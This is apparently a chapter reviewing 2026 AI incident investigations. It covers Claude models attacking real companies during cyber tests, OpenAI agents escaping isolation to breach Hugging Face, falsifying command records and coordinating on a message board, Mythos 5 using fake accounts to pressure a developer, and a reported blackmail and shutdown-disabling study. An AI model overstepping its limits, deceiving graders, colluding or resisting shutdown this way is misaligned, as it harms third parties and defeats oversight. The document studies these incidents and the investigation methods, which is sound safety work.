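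Companies also control what outsiders can read. Anthropic completely removed one incident from the public version of its August report. The Mythos 5 review criticized the removal and judged the incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published that criticism and called it fair. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review but removed nothing from it.

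Even an honest account can contain mistakes that favor the company. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about automated research. Readers of the published summary couldn't have noticed this without seeing the individual responses.

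## Re-running the 2026 Claude incidents to find their cause

Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests that Anthropic believed had no connection to the internet. Anthropic explained these incidents three times in the summer of 2026, and its last explanation contradicted part of the first. Unlike people investigating the analysts who misjudged Iraq, Anthropic's investigators could rerun the decisions they were studying. They had a record of each session and still had the models, so they could restart a model partway through an incident, change the evidence it was given, and see whether it did the same thing again.

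### What the models did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machine and find a piece of hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. They also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

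| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | A simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | A simulation, until it recognized the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Real, but part of the exercise |
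| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system after trying and failing to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic began checking its tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents by the next day and published its first explanation, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that surrounds a model during a test. In its view, the models had behaved much as their instructions implied and had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones.

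On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what it did. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named an operational failure and two alignment failures. The first alignment failure was motivated reasoning, which meant interpreting the evidence in whatever way let the model continue. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

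In its full assessment of September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The assessment also added the Opus 4.6 incident from January. SecurityWeek reports that the first scan had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found while compiling material for METR's independent investigation. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

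Part of the change was in what Anthropic counted as misalignment. In July it stressed that no model was pursuing a goal of its own. Its Alignment Science Blog uses a similar standard, describing agentic misalignment as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions. In September Anthropic still found no sign of such a goal, but it now counted biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment too. It also changed its view of the facts. In July it wrote that Claude believed the package library was part of the simulation, but by September it doubted that this belief was entirely genuine.

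### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic mainly read the reasoning that a model writes between its actions. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defenses against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times. In 72% of its steps it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in most of the rest it ignored the question of whether the internet was real.

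Models don't always write out everything that influences them, and even a complete record of a model's reasoning can be weak evidence of what it believes. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have sincerely mistaken the internet for a simulation or to have been rationalizing an attack. If a sincere model would write "this is a simulation" 95% of the time and a rationalizing one 80% of the time, reading those words raises the probability that the model was sincere only from 50% to 54%.

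The investigators also questioned the models by cutting a saved session short, inserting a question from a human and recording the answer. Just after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure was near zero by the time it published the package. It admitted possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% versus 13%). When investigators asked why it was continuing despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%.

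The wording of a question affects the answer. When investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization to access the real company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that the authorization didn't cover this. Opus 4.7 may never have considered the point before, or the second question may have made the expected answer obvious.

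### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, the investigators showed each piece separately to copies of the model that hadn't seen the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had treated only about 1% of them that way. For the research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

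The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The investigators asked the copies directly, while the original model commented only on what it noticed. The original had also read instructions that said it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt the first signs of a connection.

That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose a model that has read the instructions puts the chance of a real connection at 1%. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should raise it to about 91%. The false instruction is therefore a much better excuse for Mythos 5's early interpretations than for its later ones. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

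### Resampling with altered evidence

A counterfactual test changes one element of a past case to find out whether the result would have differed. Historians can only argue about the answer, but investigators studying an AI system can edit the saved record, run the model many times from that point, and count how often it takes each action. They call this resampling.

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that it was real should have made it attack less. The investigators added technical details, such as genuine certificate information, just before it committed to the upload. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, it then wrote that the target might be real, but it carried on just as often as before. The table gives the results of several such edits.

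| Model | Change to the record | Carried on without it | Carried on with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the site belonged to an established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |
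| Research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |
| Research model | A statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the target was real | 94.5% | 0% |

The results point to a different explanation for each model. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real, and its behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission. The research model responded to evidence that the situation was real, but reliably only when the investigators put that conclusion into its reasoning. Mythos 5 gave up its original route only after the record included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Its stated belief therefore had some influence on its behavior, but any remaining doubt was enough for it to continue.

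Resampling also overturned one of the July conclusions. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" because the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognized a real company. When investigators replayed that moment for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, independent of the others, it would still have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

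Anthropic and Irregular set up the tests without stating in the instructions which systems were in scope. Anthropic thought in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had stated this. In another experiment, the investigators inserted a reminder about scope into the Mythos 5 session. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a session with nearly 1,900 actions might have become less effective in the same way, though it might also have kept the model from forming the plan.

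The method has weaknesses. Another AI model has to invent the outside systems' replies, which may be unrealistic. The model being tested also sees its own earlier harmful actions in the record and may simply continue the pattern. AI graders classified most of the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Looking inside the model

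Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. It used one tool that translates activations into short written explanations and another that measures how closely a model's activations resemble those that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 points. At 44 of these, the first tool produced an explanation suggesting that the environment was real, although the model had written nothing to suggest that.

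This might mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. But the translation tool can produce false explanations. Some of its explanations, such as "building a justification for continuing", could also just describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

### Replicating the incidents in simulation

Resampling starts from a session that has already gone wrong, so it can't show how often a model would get into that situation. To measure that, Anthropic built new exercises in which an AI model simulated the outside world. In one exercise, the only solution was outside the permitted systems. The investigators counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

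Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These results support Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. They give less support to its suggestion in July that more advanced models behave better, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of runs.

The percentages aren't estimates of what would happen in real use. The AI model running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behavior, and impossible tasks may be rare outside tests. Every model that did serious harm had also said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake, and a model that would attack a simulated company might not attack a real one. Mythos 5 had attacked a real one, but nobody knows whether Opus 5 would.

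Another reason for caution is that the replications may overstate the danger. The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. If Claude models react in the same way, one that thinks it is supposed to win a hacking game may do worse than it would in real use, because it may not realize that the test is about restraint.

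Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The July mistake is a reason to doubt that ranking, because Anthropic had read the reasoning by then, and comparisons that didn't depend on the model's account of itself did much to expose the error.

### The search for a root cause

The experiments show what the models responded to during the incidents, but not how they came to respond that way. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

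It did find milder versions of the behavior. Mythos 5 recognized a rule and then argued its way around it in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The falling rate suggests training wasn't rewarding the habit overall. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its environment was simulated. These were mostly tasks on mock websites where a fault blocked the proper solution. The model was right about being in a simulation, so it may have learned to assume one whenever it was unsure.

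Anthropic also suspected reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. To test this, it trained an Opus model on 80 exercises that models could cheat on. In 38% of runs, that model attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's models had entered. None of Anthropic's released models did so. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the Claude incidents because the released models had done far less reward hacking in training.

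The most specific finding concerns Anthropic's decision to leave a few exercises out of Mythos 5's training. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without. In a later experiment, it resumed from the middle of the training with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Because the new set was larger than the one left out, the difference doesn't show how much the omission itself mattered.

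### Mistake or misalignment

Researchers have begun to call this kind of inquiry model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines a harmful action as misalignment if the AI system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if it didn't realize it was causing harm. The remedy depends on which it was. A simple filter may be enough to stop a model from deleting files by mistake, but a model that intends to delete them will find a way around the filter.

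The post lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example:

- Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results to replace damaging claims about Anthropic. It had taken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, which its training had taught it to ignore.
- Some models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They were unsure which of two instructions came first, and stopped once the researchers told them.
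- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line telling it to consider what the situation meant for its goals.

Examples like these made Anthropic's first reading of the incidents plausible. But the post includes them because they had innocent explanations, so they can't show how often alarming behavior is harmless.

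*Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same problem, offers six practice environments in which models behave in concerning ways, and a procedure in which investigators generate hypotheses about the cause and then check what each one predicts. The Alignment Forum post describes a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes bypassed a check on its code instead of fixing the errors the check had found. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it knew that its developers would disapprove, it should have tried to hide the bypass, but it never chose the narrower review that would have missed it. The post concludes that the model was avoiding work and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that the model might have hidden its actions in a different test.

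The Claude incidents don't fit neatly into either category. Opus 4.7 thought it had permission, so its attack looks like a mistake, though a careless one. Mythos 5 could recognize the truth but kept interpreting the evidence in favor of continuing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so it hasn't been shown to meet the stricter definition of misalignment. Whether it was aware may not have an answer, since one part of a model can represent a belief that another part doesn't use.

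### Which human judgments were wrong

The configuration error and the models' conduct were both necessary for the incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened in a properly sealed environment, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found the internet open. Several human judgments contributed to these two failures, and some of those judgments were more excusable than others.

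Anthropic considered it safe to run models without their usual filters because it thought the models couldn't reach anything real. It says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. If so, the connection was an unknown factor, and nobody knowingly accepted the danger. It was also easy to find. Someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and when Anthropic looked for signs of internet access in July, it found some on the first day.

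Anthropic's existing checks were unlikely to reveal the problem because it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first scan contained the attacks. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

Nobody checked more carefully because the risk model was faulty. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional companies "may appear to be low-risk". It had relied largely on the configuration of the environment, with few other safeguards if that failed. Anthropic understood this danger elsewhere. From April it had put great effort into securing its own systems, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But by its own account, this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

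Anthropic's alignment audit before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had already described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but its assessors had underestimated how far the behavior could go, which is an error in the risk model.

Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It later built one within weeks using its ordinary audit software, so it could have done so earlier. If Mythos 5 would have done serious harm in 82% of runs, five runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem. But the designers of the replication already knew what to look for. Without that knowledge, testers might have tried many other combinations first, so a reviewer who called this test obvious would be showing hindsight bias.

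There is better evidence that the assessors should have tested impossible tasks in general. Months before the July report, Anthropic was already removing broken exercises from its training because they encouraged models to cheat. This gave the assessors a reason to ask what a model would do when a test broke down. They could therefore have partly discovered how severe the problem was, even if they couldn't have discovered the exact circumstances.

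In 2025, Anthropic based its low estimate of sabotage risk partly on the claim that its audit could detect dangerous goals. The incidents show that a model could pass the audit and still attack real companies for hours. They don't refute the claim, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task.

**The choice of which Mythos 5 to release.** Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises on impossible tasks was a mistake based on imperfect information, but the choice was defensible given what it believed at the time. It suspected that the exercises made the model lazy and had little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable.

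The evidence was weak because Anthropic wasn't closely tracking biased reasoning then, so its tests couldn't reliably show whether the exercises reduced it. The later experiment shows Anthropic could have measured the effect, though a reviewer would need to know how long doing so would have delayed the release. Anthropic's statement that it won't accept "this sort of compromise" with more powerful models suggests it also thinks it gave usability too much weight.

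Anthropic published its first explanation in July, a week after it began the review. It had good reasons to disclose the incidents quickly, and it warned that it might revise the details. But it could have reported the incidents without saying what Claude believed.

The July report already contained some of the evidence against Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and observed that a human would probably have realized that the package was going to the real PyPI. Its earlier research had also shown that models don't always write out their thinking. Careful analysts with the same material would have left the cause open, so Anthropic could have caught this error of interpretation. It made a similar error in treating the research model's single decision to stop as a hopeful sign, although it did say that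 it needed more tests to be confident.

The number of incidents was wrong for a different reason. Anthropic had used an AI search to choose which transcripts to scan, and the search missed some from runs with internet access. Staff could have found the missing batch earlier, since they came across it the next month while doing something else.

If Anthropic had kept to the first diagnosis, it could have sealed the environment without changing how Mythos 5 behaved elsewhere. In simulated software tasks unrelated to security testing, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs. By August 31, Anthropic had introduced isolation checks, explicit limits in the instructions and live monitoring, and was expanding its training on when to stop. When Anthropic tested various monitors on the saved incidents, some caught all of them, but others missed at least one.

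### Were the October cases new failures?

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more unwanted behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and rated them significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. If the new cases happened after August, they would suggest that the repairs had failed or were too narrow.

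At least one of the incidents happened before the repairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026), which Fortune dates to July (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). A Ukrainian news report adds that Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July (Sizov, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, 2026), so the others could have happened before or after the repairs.

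The dates matter less for judging how widely Anthropic had looked. The July review covered only security tests in which a model might have reached the internet by accident. According to Sizov, the agents in the October cases had to find information online, so sealing the environment off from the internet would have made the task impossible. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. That prevents further harm during these tests, but it also means they can't show how the models behave on the real internet.

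## Outside investigations of AI incidents and risk reports

Anthropic chose which experiments to run on its own incidents and which results to publish. Outside investigators have less reason to excuse a company's mistakes, but they usually depend on the company for evidence and sometimes for permission to publish. METR worked under these conditions in 2026 when it investigated one serious incident at OpenAI and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

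### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could break into software. The test, called ExploitGym, requires a model to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task independently. It intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

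The agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They turned it into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

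Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on:

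1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behavior?

OpenAI added the seventh question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May, and most of a later attack in which the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's network.

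The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The evidence changed considerably between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 | The team found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
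| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | The team had just over 90% of the activity on the main message board |

The investigators discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. After the third visit, the team could trace 99 out of 100 messages to an agent in its collection.

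Other investigators could use this check whenever a company selects the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with. The check can't reveal activity missing from both records. In this case OpenAI supplied both, and METR found signs that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs.

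The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI hadn't included such a check in its version of the test, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

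The agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking Hugging Face. At least one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. By the definition that separates misalignment from mistakes, this is a clearer case of misalignment than the Claude incidents, because the agents knew they were violating their instructions.

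The agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. METR couldn't rule out more skillful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

### AI tools that excuse bad behavior

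Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, and many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarize them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second analysis, another copy of Sol suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board.

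Sol also made ordinary errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. METR saw no evidence that Sol was lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

An analyst's bias toward leniency makes their reassuring findings weaker evidence than their alarming ones. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI agents under investigation often tried to deceive people. A reliable analyst would report little sign of deception 10% of the time if the agents did and 90% of the time if they didn't, so such a report should lower the reviewer's estimate to 10%. If a lenient analyst would report little sign of deception 50% of the time when the agents did and 90% of the time when they didn't, the same report should lower the estimate only to 36%.

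The falsified commands show that this problem is real. An earlier search for deception missed them, and the team found them only during the third visit. If falsified commands were as common in the original 285 transcripts as in the full collection, those transcripts contained about 20 cases. The later discovery may therefore owe more to a better search than to better data.

### What the investigators could not ask

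The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned fixes.

The team couldn't run the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of resampling Anthropic used on the Claude incidents. The investigators could see that agents given impossible tasks had turned to cheating, but couldn't test whether they would have stopped if allowed to report that a task was impossible.

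OpenAI investigated the training itself and found that agents had increasingly probed their environments and communicated without permission during a training run that contributed to the main model. But it had improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident, so these results don't show that its June monitoring would have revealed the trend.

The excluded subjects also include most of the human judgments behind the incident. On July 4, heavy agent activity crashed the package service. OpenAI's security team blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator access and rebuilt the service, and the company let its tests resume. Within a day, agents were communicating through the service again.

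OpenAI says an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the board or recognize how significant the communication was. If this is right, resuming the tests may have been reasonable given what those leaders believed, but analysts who also knew about the May observations would have had good reason to expect the agents to look for another route. The cause would then be a fact the leaders didn't know but could have found out, and OpenAI would need to improve how warnings reach the people in charge.

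This explanation depends on who knew what, which METR had no mandate to check. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to recognize a warning would suggest a faulty risk model, while ignoring one that somebody had understood would be a bad choice.

It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards because it trusted its isolation too much or because it knowingly accepted the danger. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had left such safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason to turn off filters that block hacking, but an alarm that only alerted staff need not have affected the results. A reviewer would need records from before the tests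 to tell which explanation is right.

The general danger was foreseeable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had assessed agents inside four companies, including OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from restricted environments. The scale of the July attack was harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled a post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But an outsider's surprise is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have predicted, because OpenAI had seen its agents' behavior in May.

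### The dispute about independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the report. METR could describe the terms of the investigation and state whether important information was missing.

Critics argued that the team was too small, the scope too narrow and the report not truly independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could edit the text and could refuse to invite METR back after the next incident. Some wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

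METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions and called the investigation an excellent precedent.

Defenders replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the evidence, and that a limited outside inquiry was much better than having only the company's account. The team's understanding improved greatly with each visit, which supports their case. But the extra visits only improved the answers to the original seven questions, and didn't let the team investigate why OpenAI had resumed the tests or whether its repairs would work.

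### METR's proposal for investigations

METR published a more ambitious plan on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, AI companies would record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations, examining what happened and then looking for the root cause. The table compares the main parts of the plan with the Hugging Face investigation.

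| Proposed question or access | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, how they reasoned, and whether they deceived people or colluded | Included |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse | Excluded |
| Whether particular training runs caused the behavior | Excluded |
| Whether the planned repairs address the root cause | Excluded |
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
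| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Ability to search the training data for similar behavior | None |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face report covered a narrower investigation and appeared four weeks after the agreement.

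The plan is mainly designed to explain why an AI system misbehaved. An investigator who carried out all of it might still not know whether the people in charge had misread their evidence or ignored it. To find out, the investigator would also need the company's risk estimates, internal warnings and records of who approved each decision.

### Reviews that separate the reasoning from the answer

Outsiders can also examine a safety judgment before anyone knows how it turned out, which keeps their review free of hindsight and outcome bias. The review gives later reviewers direct evidence of what careful analysts would have concluded, which is the hardest thing to establish in the substitution test.

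METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other materials that Anthropic supplied. METR agreed in March that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that the model might behave better when it recognized that it was being tested. METR had also noticed minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected that there was more they hadn't caught.

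Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic discovered only in August. The incident supports METR's doubts about the tests, though it doesn't show that the "very low" risk rating was wrong, since the attack was far from a catastrophe. It also shows that outside reviewers can miss what a company has missed, because METR couldn't consider an incident that Anthropic hadn't yet found.

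In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

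METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic then planned changes to its report. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover them, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

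An argument can be weak even when its conclusion is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can automate research. A survey result that is only 1.2 times as likely if the model can't do this as if it can would lower the estimate to 17%. A test result that is ten times as likely if it can't would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If the model in fact can't automate research, a company that says so but publishes only the survey is correct but hasn't given a good reason for its conclusion.

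If a catastrophe had followed, METR's May review would have been strong evidence that Anthropic's reasoning was faulty, because METR had identified the weakness in advance. It would have been weaker evidence that better reasoning could have prevented the catastrophe, because METR had reached the same conclusion as Anthropic from better evidence. Even if nothing goes wrong, the review gives Anthropic a reason to fix its survey before relying on it for a more capable model.

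### How access affects a review

METR did two reviews of the August 2026 risk report, with very different access for each. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misalignment, where Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". They had only the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether the company left something out.

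The November review of the section on automated research was part of a broader assessment for which Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

In the November review, METR concluded that catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the danger is still low, so that a company has time to prepare. A company can therefore estimate the current risk correctly but miss the signal to start preparing for a greater one.

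METR has also tested safeguards directly. It lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its own agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This kind of test can reveal a findable unknown factor that rereading a risk report would not.

### The Claude incidents

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate the Claude incidents, but METR doesn't appear to have published any results. Its list of updates through November 5 includes no such report, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so its absence is only weak evidence that no report on the Claude incidents exists.

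The UK AI Security Institute investigated a related incident from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. In one case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Because the institute ran the tests, it didn't depend on Anthropic for the original evidence.

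The institute and Anthropic published separate reports in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized they were being tested. The disagreement matters for the next safety judgment because only improved training would be a reason to expect better behavior in real use.

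## How to run a retrospective on a safety judgment

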